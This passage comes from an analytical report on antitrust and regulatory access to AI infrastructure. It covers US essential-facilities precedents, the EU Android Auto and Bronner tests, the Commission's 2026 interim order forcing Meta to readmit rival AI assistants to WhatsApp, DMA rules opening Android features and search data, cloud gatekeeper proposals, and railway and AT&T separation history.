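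The plaintiff would also have to show that the missing feature was essential, not merely useful. Taladay quotes an appeals court's view that a facility is essential only if its owner could use it to "eliminate competition in the downstream market". Apple could probably do that by removing every competing assistant from the iPhone, but not by reserving one button for Siri.

Slow or partial access would be a difficult issue for any of these assets. The MCI ruling supports a plaintiff who can show that the owner made its service worse on purpose. *Trinko* helps the defendant, because the law firm in that case also complained of poor service and lost. A plaintiff's best evidence would probably be an internal document like AT&T's study, which few people outside the company would see.

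### Several owners and no monopolist

The main difficulty with compute is that the MCI test requires a single monopolist. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned about 55 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but none of them owned close to half on its own. A start-up refused by all three could be in serious trouble, but each company could truthfully say that it had no monopoly and that the start-up was free to ask the others.

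The three cloud companies would face a stricter rule if they agreed with one another to refuse. In its *Aspen* opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that if three independent rivals with a similar share of the market had together done what the ski company did, they would have broken the law automatically. But each cloud company may refuse on its own because it prefers its own laboratory or existing partners, and courts don't treat similar decisions as a conspiracy without evidence that the companies coordinated them.

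*Terminal Railroad* is the closest precedent for a facility with several powerful owners, since no single railway dominated St. Louis, and it would fit an AI consortium quite well. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft jointly built the only data centre able to train the next generation of models, and admitted other developers only by unanimous consent. An excluded developer could ask for membership or use on equal terms, as the excluded railways did, but would have to show that it couldn't build or rent anything comparable. A judge might accept a five-year wait for a grid connection as evidence of this, although it is a weaker obstacle than the river and hills of St. Louis.

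The precedent wouldn't apply to the industry as it is now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own separate data centres and compete to rent them out, as the ferry and the two bridges competed before the merger that the Supreme Court condemned. All three have invested in Anthropic, so it slightly resembles the terminal company. But Anthropic chooses its own customers, and a business it refuses can go to OpenAI. The comparison would become much stronger if the investors gained a veto over who could use Claude and no other model were an adequate substitute.

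If a court ordered a consortium to open its data centre, the most valuable part of the St. Louis decree might be the rule that gave a railway access while its case was still pending, because a start-up without chips would probably run out of money long before a slow case ended. MCI sued AT&T in 1974, and in 1983 the appeals court sent the case back for a new trial on damages.

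## The duty to supply in European law and the WhatsApp case

In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp while it investigates the company. The St. Louis decree similarly allowed a court to admit a railway during its dispute. The Commission's order applies Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. European courts have long held that refusing to supply a competitor can be an abuse, but the competitor usually had to prove that it had no substitute for what it was refused. In 2025 the Court of Justice dropped this requirement, called indispensability, for platforms whose owners built them partly for others to use.

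### Newspapers, television listings and Windows

The leading case on indispensability is the European Court of Justice's *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a newspaper with less than 4 percent of Austria's daily circulation. The competing publisher Mediaprint had almost half, and ran the only home-delivery service that covered the whole country. Bronner offered to pay to use it, and Mediaprint refused. The judges held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it meets three conditions:

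1. It is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
2. The owner has no objective justification for it.
3. The service is indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could still sell newspapers by post and in shops, and nothing prevented other publishers from setting up a second delivery service, alone or together. *Der Standard* was too small to afford one, but that didn't matter, because Bronner would have had to show that a second service would be unprofitable even with a circulation like Mediaprint's. An AI start-up would have the same difficulty with compute. It could easily prove that it can't afford a large data centre, but several companies already run them profitably.

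The conditions came largely from the *Magill* case of 1995, in which an Irish publisher wanted to print a weekly guide to all television channels. Each broadcaster sold a guide to its own programmes and refused to license its listings. Viewers had no complete weekly guide, and nobody else had the listings, so the court upheld an order requiring the broadcasters to license them.

A lower European court relaxed the conditions somewhat in 2007. Microsoft had withheld technical information that other companies needed to make their servers work properly with Windows computers. Those companies were still selling servers, but the court held that it was enough that the refusal risked eliminating all *effective* competition. They also didn't need to plan a specific new product, as Magill had, because the refusal held back technical development. It was therefore already easier to claim interoperability,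 the ability of one company's product to work with another's, than access to a rival's newspaper delivery service.

### Android Auto

Android Auto puts apps from an Android phone on a car's screen. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), Google launched it in 2015 and by late 2018 was offering developers templates for making multimedia and messaging apps work on it. The Italian energy company Enel wanted the same for JuicePass, its app for finding and booking charging stations. Google refused, and in April 2021 the Italian competition authority found that Google had abused its dominant position.

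The authority tried to fit its decision to *Bronner* by reasoning that access was indispensable because people had no other convenient and safe way to use the app while driving (Castillo de la Torre, *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, 2025). Google had a good answer, which was that drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without Android Auto and that competing apps were also growing without it (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025).

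On 25 February 2025 the Court of Justice made that answer much less useful. It ruled that access to a platform doesn't have to be indispensable if the owner "did not develop the platform solely for the needs of its own business" but also intended others to use it (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The *Bronner* conditions protect a company's incentive to invest in something for its own use, because it might not build it if competitors could demand a share. A company that builds a platform for other companies' apps has already decided that sharing is worthwhile.

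The owner can still refuse if the connection would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. Otherwise, it must develop the connection within a reasonable time, but it may charge an appropriate fee that takes account of its costs and allows it some benefit. The Italian administrative court of appeal later upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *Italy*.

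The test in *Android Auto* is much easier for a rival assistant to meet than the one in *Bronner*, which would require the maker of Claude to show that it couldn't do business without a feature of Android. Under *Android Auto*, the company could win by showing that Google was dominant, had built Android for outside apps as well as its own, and was refusing the feature without good reason in a way that could harm competition.

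### How Meta shut out the other assistants

In May 2022, Meta opened the WhatsApp for Business API, which businesses use to exchange messages with their customers, to businesses of all sizes. AI companies then used it to let people message an assistant like any other contact. Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to the Commission's decision as cited in Schrepel (2026), *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies, which it classed as service messages.

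On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose assistants. Travel agents and other businesses could keep using the API, and Meta AI stayed in WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp and told its users there to move to the ChatGPT app, and Microsoft announced in November that Copilot would leave too, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

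The Italian authority moved first because it was already investigating how Meta had put its own assistant in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to that case in November, arguing that AI companies had an "unrepeatable" opportunity to train their models at that moment and that Meta had exclusive access to an enormous number of users. According to escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, the proposed measures were meant to suspend the ban and stop further changes to WhatsApp that would promote Meta AI at competitors' expense. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* (2026) reports that the authority imposed interim measures in December.

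The Commission's case initially covered the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans new assistants immediately, and existing ones from 15 January 2026 |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its investigation |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends formal objections and warns of interim measures |
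| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits the assistants for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee and extends its investigation to Italy |
| 13 May 2026 | Start of a month of free access that Meta offered during talks |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision, case AT.41034 |

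Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

### The Commission's reasoning

The Commission may impose interim measures if a company appears at first sight to be breaking competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had done so only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, Rogers and Fila attribute this infrequent use mainly to a belief that the legal threshold is hard to meet, and find that several national authorities have used interim measures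 more readily.

The European Commission provisionally found that Meta has dominated the EEA market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). People find it hard to leave WhatsApp because their contacts are on it, and few of those contacts are on a new messaging service. The Commission did not need to find that Meta dominated the market for AI assistants.

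Meta argued that its competitors didn't need WhatsApp. The Commission replied that "access does not need to be indispensable", because Meta had developed the API for other companies and kept it open to them from at least May 2022. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found that the WhatsApp decision was the only one to cite *Android Auto*. The Commission also used past supply in a new way, as one reason not to apply the stricter test for refusals at all. In earlier cases where a dominant company cut off a customer, the Commission and the courts considered past supply as one fact within that test.

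The decision also limits the argument that forced sharing discourages investment. Meta had already chosen to build the API and let others use it, so the Commission held that Meta "cannot subsequently argue" that their access would weaken its reasons to invest. This reasoning is persuasive for money Meta has already spent, but less so for future platforms, because companies will take the ruling into account when they decide whether to open them.

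**The fee.** The Commission treated Meta's March fee as equivalent to a ban. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, called it "not economically sustainable" for competitors. A simple calculation supports this. Someone who gets ten replies a day receives 300 a month, for which the assistant's owner would owe Meta

300 × €0.0490 = €14.70 to 300 × €0.1323 = €39.69

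If each reply has 100 words and text costs $20 per million words, as in the earlier example of mass persuasion, producing 300 replies costs about 60 cents. The fee would be more than 20 times the cost of producing the replies. A company offering a free assistant couldn't pay it, and one charging €20 a month would keep little or lose money.

Meta also argued that the assistants put technical pressure on its systems. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected this as a justification for excluding them. Network strain is a legitimate concern, and under *Android Auto* an owner may protect its platform's integrity. But a company worried about traffic could apply the same message limit to every heavy user, whereas Meta excluded a type of competitor.

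**Irreparable harm.** The Commission thought small companies could still challenge big ones in the market for assistants, but might not be able to later. Assistants that lose users also lose data and the chance to improve. Ribera warned that the market might have "tipped" towards one company by the time the Commission reached a final decision, and a fine wouldn't bring back a start-up that had closed.

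Ribera also suspected that Meta wanted to use WhatsApp's reach to help Meta AI and shut out its rivals. That suspicion fits the earlier formula, in which cutting off a rival is profitable when the profit from users who switch exceeds the revenue the owner gives up. Meta was earning nothing from the service messages, so even a few new users for Meta AI would have made the ban profitable, unless it drove people away from WhatsApp.

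### Meta's case

In a statement carried by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay". But Meta itself had made these messages free less than a year before the ban. OpenAI could afford a fee, but the order also protects much smaller companies. According to Ribera, half of the complainants were American AI companies, and the others included small European ones.

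Meta's argument is strongest on legal grounds. Under *Android Auto*, a platform owner may ask for appropriate payment, but the Commission set the price at zero for up to three years. Schrepel studied 108 decisions and judgments on access, covering 73 cases since 1974, and found no earlier Article 102 order in which the Commission set the price at zero. The Commission's decision doesn't settle what fee would be lawful. If Meta had asked for a tenth of its March fee, the Commission would have found it much harder to call the fee a ban.

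Meta also said that people can reach assistants through app stores, websites, devices and partnerships, and that the Commission is wrong to treat WhatsApp as a key route (Total Telecom's *Let third-party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*). Meta is probably right about ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than the 50 million people who had ever used it on WhatsApp. OpenAI could also send those WhatsApp users to its own app. A small company whose users know its assistant only as a WhatsApp contact is less likely to persuade them to install a new app.

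This is a problem for the Commission because the company best able to show that it lost many users is also the least likely to be driven out of the market. The Commission needs evidence about the smaller companies, such as how many of their users followed them to an app after 15 January and how many stopped using their services.

### Could the order fail in court?

Meta said it would challenge the order in the General Court, the EU's lower court. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Meta would have to request a suspension separately. Schrepel described the order as still in force in November, with the main investigation undecided.

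The Commission issued a similar order in 2001. IMS Health sold data on medicine sales in Germany, organised by a map of 1,860 districts that its customers had come to rely on, and the Commission ordered it to license the map to competitors. Within a few months, according to the law firm Steptoe, the court suspended the order because it seriously doubted the Commission's reading of the law and thought the harm could still be repaired. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

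The WhatsApp order also depends on a new reading of the law, but the Commission has more support this time. Only 16 months earlier, the Court of Justice had set aside the indispensability requirement for platforms built for outsiders to use. Meta has less to lose from temporary access than IMS Health did, because it doesn't have to reveal anything or license its own work, and it had offered the same service voluntarily.

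Meta could still argue that it built the API for shops and airlines to talk to their customers, not for other companies to offer a complete AI assistant inside WhatsApp. The *Android Auto* judgment makes this argument difficult. Google had opened Android Auto only to certain kinds of app, which didn't include charging apps, but the court still didn't require Enel to show that access was indispensable. Meta's position looks weaker than Google's because Meta's terms hadn't restricted general-purpose assistants and it had let several operate for months or years.

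In the main case, the Commission must meet the full standard of proof. Steptoe expects the decisive questions to be whether access is indispensable and whether losing it eliminates effective competition. If the judges ask those questions, the Commission will probably lose, given how many people use assistants without WhatsApp. But Steptoe wrote before the Commission published its reasoning, which rejects indispensability as the test. Under that reasoning, the Commission would have to prove that Meta's conduct departed from fair competition and was capable of excluding rivals, but not that every rival would fail.

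The courts may also change when *Bronner* applies. In a pending case about a Bulgarian gas company, BEH, an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended in April 2026 finding that *Bronner* could still apply to a pipeline built with public money. The case isn't about a digital platform, so it may not help Meta directly, but a judgment that applied *Bronner* more broadly would weaken the Commission's position.

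### Acting before the evidence is complete

Interim measures trade accuracy for speed. Suppose that wrongly leaving the assistants outside WhatsApp would cost the public €400 million, while wrongly admitting them would cost €100 million. If p is the probability that Meta is breaking the law, an order does more good than harm when

p × 400 > (1 − p) × 100, or p > 20%

If a final ruling could repair most of the damage, so that waiting cost only €50 million, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether the harm is irreparable. European law is stricter than this calculation because the Commission must first show an apparent infringement, however large the possible harm.

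The order came less than eight months after the ban, whereas 13 years passed between the first complaint about Android's contracts and the final judgment. The order still came too late to prevent disruption. OpenAI and Microsoft had already told people using ChatGPT and Copilot on WhatsApp to leave, and neither company had confirmed plans to return when the order came out. Start-ups deciding whether to build on WhatsApp also have to consider that their free access may end in 2029 or earlier.

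Three years is a long time for an interim measure in a market that changes this fast. If the main case takes the full three years, the interim decision may affect competition more than the final one, even though Meta will have had to follow it without a full finding against it. The Commission could reduce this problem by deciding the main case quickly or by using the time to work out a fair fee.

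The order also leaves Meta AI in WhatsApp's search bar, while users have to find other assistants as contacts. Meta could comply and still win most new users through this placement. The Commission relied on Article 102 because, as Steptoe explains, none of the Digital Markets Act's obligations covered the ban on assistants.

### Interfaces that were closed from the start

The WhatsApp case was easy in one respect, because the Commission could order Meta to restore its earlier terms. There are no earlier terms to restore for a phone button that has only ever opened the platform owner's assistant. A rival seeking access to the button would have to argue that the relevant platform is the whole operating system, which the owner built for outside apps. The owner would answer that the button is a separate feature built for its own use. *Android Auto* favours the rival, since Google had to consider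 a kind of app it had never admitted, but a court could still accept a good security reason for keeping a feature private.

Suppose that Meta sells glasses that have never run outside software or any assistant except Meta AI. Meta built that interface for its own business, so *Bronner* would probably apply. Another AI company would have to show that it had no substitute for the glasses, which would be nearly impossible while people still had phones.

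The distinction gives companies a reason to stay closed. Suppose a platform would be worth €100 million to its owner if it never admitted competitors, €90 million if it admitted them permanently, and €120 million if it admitted them while it was growing and shut them out later. Without the European rule, the owner would open the platform and later close it. Because the rule prevents the later closure, the owner would never open the platform, and users would lose even the early years of choice. If permanent openness were worth €110 million instead of €90 million, the owner would open the platform and the rule would keep it open.

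Most large interfaces are probably closer to the second case. Android and WhatsApp became more useful because outside companies could reach people through them, and an owner that refused all of those companies would lose much of that value. The rule is therefore a fairly good response to the strategy that Besanson calls "open early, closed late". It offers less protection against a company that already has enough users to launch a new product without outside help.

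### Compute built for the owner's own models

The same distinction divides compute. The table shows which test would probably apply if the owner were dominant.

| Asset | Whom the owner built it for | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's business API | Other businesses | *Android Auto* |
| An assistant button inside an open phone system | The system for others, the button perhaps only for itself | Disputed |
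| Glasses that run only the maker's assistant | Itself | *Bronner* |
| Cloud capacity for rent | Customers | *Android Auto*, but a full data centre may justify refusal |
| A data centre for the owner's own models | Itself | *Bronner* |

A developer that wanted to use Meta's own training cluster would have to meet the *Bronner* conditions, and would fail as long as it could rent chips elsewhere. It would have a stronger case for access to Google's cloud, because Google built it to serve customers. But Google owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and European courts normally presume dominance only when a company holds about half of a market. Article 102 doesn't restrict a refusal by a company that isn't dominant, even if it built the data centre to serve customers.

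Some compute is hard to place in either group. SpaceX's Colossus began as a place to train Grok, and the company later leased capacity there to Anthropic. Under *Android Auto*, giving outsiders access is evidence of why a company built something, but a lease signed after construction is weak evidence of the original purpose. A new hall that SpaceX built for Anthropic would be easier to classify. Public funding can also matter, since the Court of Justice has held that *Bronner* does not protect infrastructure that was publicly financed and isn't owned by the company running it. If a government pays for a data centre and keeps the building in public ownership, rivals could therefore find it easier to demand access.

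Even a dominant cloud company could cite a shortage of chips as a defence, as it could under the American test. Meta had no such defence, because WhatsApp can carry messages for a dozen assistants at once. A court could order the cloud company to treat outside developers and its own laboratory equally when capacity becomes available, but *Android Auto* gives no guidance on how to ration a scarce resource.

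## Access rules set in advance, and separation of businesses

The European Commission turned to the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to open Android features that Google had never shared with other assistants. The DMA is a 2022 law that imposes duties on large platforms in advance.

A case under Article 102 starts with a suspected abuse. The authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that the company's conduct could shut out competitors. It must repeat most of this for the next company or practice. Under the DMA, the Commission first designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, such as a search engine or a phone's operating system. Six months later a fixed list of duties applies to that service, and the Commission can enforce them without proving that a breach harmed competition. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) contrasts this with antitrust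 cases, which can take a decade to produce remedies.

Companies usually qualify as gatekeepers by size. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The company can contest the presumption, and after an investigation the Commission can also designate a service that falls short of these numbers. According to the Council of the European Union, the duties covered 23 services in 2025, and Meta's Marketplace that year became the first to drop off the list because it no longer met the thresholds.

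A fixed list is quick to apply, but it covers only the practices that lawmakers had in mind when they wrote it. They adopted this list in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### Opening Android to other assistants

Since March 2024, Google has been required to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. Almost two years later, Gemini was still practically the only assistant that could wake at a spoken command, follow what was on the screen or act inside other apps. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do. On 16 July it adopted two binding decisions, one on Android and one on search data, which it announced in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

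The Android decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12, because it includes a measure on integration with Google's own apps that the Commission doesn't list separately.

| Purpose | What rival assistants can use | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the assistant | A long press on the home button | No |
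| | A spoken wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that other apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Suggestions the user hasn't asked for, based on the screen, location and so on | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting for the user | Tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Operating other apps in a hidden window, as a person would | Yes |
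| | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Running on the phone | Google's small preinstalled AI models | No |
| | The rival's own small models | No |
| | Working in the background | No |

Someone in Europe who gets an email from their landlord could then hold down the home button to open Claude instead of Gemini. Claude could see the email on the screen, find the lease in another app, draft a reply and send it. Seeing the screen would need only the user's consent, but Google could require certification before Claude searched the other app's stored data or sent anything.

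Google must provide all 11 features for free, including on phones from other manufacturers. It can't add extra steps for rivals or reserve a feature for whichever assistant is the default. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Most of this must arrive with Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words simultaneously.

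The Commission decided in less than six months, a small fraction of the time the case about Android's contracts took. But users won't see the results until almost three and a half years after Google's duty took effect. The April draft had set earlier deadlines, in early 2027.

The decision also still allows phone makers to preinstall an assistant and sell the default position, so Gemini may remain the assistant that most people encounter first. The ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, criticized the draft measures as "de facto public utility regulation" and expected them to discourage innovation across Android and possibly make phones work worse. The worry about phone performance is reasonable, since several assistants running their own models would compete for one phone's memory and battery. The effect on innovation is harder to assess, because Google has strong reasons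 to keep improving Gemini as long as it competes with ChatGPT.

### Who certifies the rivals?

Google objects on security grounds. According to Android Authority, it warns that outside apps with deep system access could bypass protections that phone makers normally check. The final decision partly meets this concern by letting Google set conditions for five "restricted" features. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it has to start taking applications. Each assessment may last four weeks, so an assistant that passes at the first attempt would be ready before the August deadline.

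The criteria are a bigger problem than the timetable. For example, Google may demand that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to measure. Independent bodies can certify assistants too, but Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints whoever hears appeals. If Google has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously harm users, it can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant.

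In Pettit's terms, Google's competitors would use these features by permission. The five restricted features are also the ones a rival most needs to do things for its users as well as talk to them. In its 2025 decision on Apple's iPhone software, the Commission had rejected this kind of arrangement, holding that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". That decision was about connected devices such as watches and headphones. An AI agent that can send messages and place orders could do much more damage, so a stricter approach may be right, but it doesn't follow that Google should be the one to apply it.

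The list of restricted features also does not match the risks very closely. Google can require certification before an assistant dims the screen, but not before it receives live audio and video from the microphone and camera.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed in April that deep access depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. Google would then no longer set the criteria. General product rules may not suit an agent that a malicious web page can trick, but the Commission could write additional criteria itself.

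It will also be harder for outsiders to notice if Google falls behind. The draft would have required Google to publish a series of progress reports, but the final decision requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. In several places the Commission also replaced a demand for a specific API with a demand for an equivalent result. Wolters Kluwer regrets this change because any developer can test an API, whereas officials have to do a lot of work to compare results. The change does have one advantage, which is that an API that works but responds slowly could satisfy a rule about APIs but would fail a rule requiring rivals' access to be as effective as Gemini's.

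### Search data for chatbots

The second decision concerns data on what people search for and which results they click. The DMA already required Google to share this data with competing search engines, but the Commission concluded that Google's offer had been ineffective. From January 2027, Google must anonymise and share the same data it collects to improve its own search engine, at a price set by a formula. Companies whose chatbots can search the web also qualify for the data.

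This goes further than Judge Mehta's remedy in the United States, which covers only some of Google's data on users' behaviour. It could help a small assistant answer questions about current events without decades of search records, but it could equally help a company as large as OpenAI. Google keeps some discretion here too, because it may refuse an applicant if sharing would create serious security or privacy risks. Anonymisation also makes the data less useful, because rare searches can identify the people who made them, and those are the searches on which a small search engine has the least data of its own.

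Neither decision carries a fine. The Commission would have to open a separate investigation to punish Google for ignoring them.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The DMA has had less effect on compute so far. It can cover cloud computing, but no cloud service has met its user thresholds. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that they should still be designated as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure, the two largest clouds in the EU. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their long-standing lead, their customers' high switching costs, and investment that seems to have outpaced that of competitors. It adds that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, and that the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand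 within their own ecosystems.

ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* replies that the Commission is confusing size with being a gateway. Designating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services would be the first use of the law's qualitative criteria alone. Missing the user thresholds is weak evidence in the companies' favour, because a bank with millions of customers may count as a single cloud user. But ICLE has a point about the word "gateway", because a shop that rents Amazon's servers reaches buyers through its own website, which it could move elsewhere at some expense, whereas a shop on Amazon's marketplace reaches them through Amazon.

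Bloomberg reported on 2 October that the Commission planned to adopt its final decision in November, although the date could slip (cited in Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). It is unclear whether the Commission kept to that plan. The companies would have six months to comply, so even a November decision would not bind them before May 2027.

Designating a cloud service under the DMA would not give anyone a right to scarce AI chips. The DMA's duty to offer fair terms of access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, and its duty to share features applies to operating systems and virtual assistants. For a cloud, the most relevant duties concern switching, data and tying one product to another. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, proposes basing a principle of "cloud neutrality"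 on the DMA's ban on restricting users' ability to switch between services. That principle might stop Microsoft from making a competitor's AI tool awkward to use on Azure, but it would be hard to interpret as a rule about who gets scarce chips.

A gatekeeper's duty not to use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them could still matter a good deal to AI developers. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers may gain that kind of insight into its business.

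The Commission is separately examining whether the duties suit cloud computing. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, that investigation covers barriers to interoperability, restricted access to data, bundling and one-sided contracts. According to PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft*, the final report is due 18 months after the investigation opened in November 2025 and could propose changes. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus* reports that the Commission's first review of the whole law found no current need to revise it.

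The Commission investigated only the two largest clouds, which excluded Google's because it has a smaller share of the European market. Microsoft complained that "ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would tilt the market, according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Open Markets Institute, the campaign group that published *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, welcomed the action against Microsoft and also wants the Commission to investigate Google Cloud.

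They are probably right. The Commission compared businesses that rent out every kind of computing, from storage to payroll software. Google owns many more AI chips than either company, and it also has Android. If the Commission had started from joint control, it would have looked at Google first.

### Neutral Inference and common carriage

Besanson models why a company might give rival apps worse service than its own, and proposes rules called Neutral Inference to prevent this. A company that runs a model for others would have to give outside apps the same quality of service as its own apps, disclose how its assistant chooses between competing services, and offer similar customers similar terms. The rules would apply only when measurable evidence shows that a company is acting as a gatekeeper.

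These duties would fill part of the gap in the DMA, because they cover speed, usage limits and missing features. Regulators could enforce them by sending the same requests through the company's app and its API and comparing the results, as Besanson suggests for detecting foreclosure. It is hard to decide which customers are similar. A hospital that pays for guaranteed capacity should get faster answers than a hobbyist, but a company could design its price plans so that only its own app qualified for the best one.

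Equal treatment also needs a rule for shortages. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips free, its own laboratory wants 60,000, and outside developers want 140,000. If everyone gets the same fraction of what they asked for, the laboratory gets 30,000, but if it claims to need 140,000, it gets 50,000. The outside developers would exaggerate too, and the regulator would have to judge how much compute each of them really needed.

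American railways had a similar problem when coal cars were scarce. They divided the cars among mines in proportion to each mine's capacity, but the Illinois Central did not count the cars that fetched coal for its own locomotives toward a mine's share. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered it to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. Under the same principle, a cloud company would have to count the chips its own laboratory uses. Capacity would be harder to measure for an AI laboratory, however, because it can find a use for almost any number of chips, while an inspector could work out how much coal a mine produced.

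Common carriage is an older and broader idea. A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve everyone who pays, at reasonable prices and without unfair discrimination. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for applying this tradition of public-utility law to the AI industry, including its cloud companies.

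It would mainly add to Neutral Inference a duty to accept customers. Anthropic could no longer forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and a cloud company couldn't turn away a start-up because it competed with a partner. Carriers have always been able to refuse dangerous goods, so Anthropic could probably still have limited access to Mythos Preview, but it would have needed to defend its criteria to a regulator. The regulator would also have to decide what price was reasonable, and would face the same difficulties that courts have in pricing access to an essential facility.

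### Forbidding one company to run both layers

Structural separation forbids one company to operate at both levels, which removes the owner's reason to break neutrality rules. The DMA normally punishes breaches with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated ones, but if the Commission finds three breaches within eight years, it can impose a version of separation by ordering the company to sell part of its business.

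In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, argues that American lawmakers used to separate railways, banks and telephone networks from the businesses that depended on them, and that dominant digital platforms should be treated the same way. Separation should be easier to enforce than neutrality, because a regulator enforcing neutrality has to inspect the company's systems every day, whereas anyone can see whether a cloud company also sells an assistant. Narechania and Sitaraman include separation among their proposals for AI, to stop a company with power at one layer from using it at the next.

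The American separations of railways from coal and of local from long-distance telephone service give some idea of how separating businesses works in practice.

### Railways and coal

Around 1900, railways owned much of the Pennsylvania coal that they carried. The law required them to charge every shipper the published rate, but this meant little when the shipper was the railway itself. In a case that the Supreme Court decided in February 1906, the Chesapeake & Ohio had agreed to deliver coal to another railway for $2.75 a ton. Buying the coal and shipping it by sea would use up $2.47, which left

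$2.75 − $2.47 = $0.28

for a rail journey that cost independent mines $1.45. A cloud company whose own laboratory pays no market price for chips could do much the same.

The court condemned that contract, and in June Congress went further with the Hepburn Act. The act's "commodities clause" forbade railways to carry across state lines any goods that they had produced or owned, or in which they had any direct or indirect interest. Congress exempted timber and whatever a railway needed for its own operations.

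The Supreme Court narrowed the clause in 1909, when it held that owning shares in a genuine coal company didn't give a railway an "interest" in that company's coal. The Lackawanna railway set up a coal company for its own shareholders and sold all its coal to that company. The court struck down the sales contract in 1915, and in 1920 it ordered the Reading holding company to separate its railway from its mines. But in 1936 the court let a railway owned by U.S. Steel keep carrying the goods of other U.S. Steel companies.

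The clause eventually broke up some of the big combinations and ended the simplest form of self-dealing. This took more than a decade of litigation, and the railways lost whatever they had saved by running mines and trains together. The most useful lesson for AI is in how the clause was drafted. A law that forbade cloud companies to own AI developers might not cover a minority stake like Google's in Anthropic, or a parent company like Alphabet that kept its cloud and its laboratory in separate subsidiaries. It would also miss control through contracts, which supply nearly all of OpenAI's compute.

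### The AT&T break-up

The Justice Department and MCI each sued AT&T in 1974. AT&T settled the department's suit, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies. It kept its long-distance network, factories and laboratories. The settlement barred the regional companies from offering long-distance service, making equipment and, at first, selling information services.

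Before the break-up, MCI's customers typically had to dial extra digits to make a call, while AT&T's did not. Afterwards, the regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and let customers choose their default. They had little reason to favour AT&T, because they no longer belonged to the same company. A phone maker with no assistant of its own would likewise have little reason to make users take extra taps to reach Claude, unless Google paid it to.

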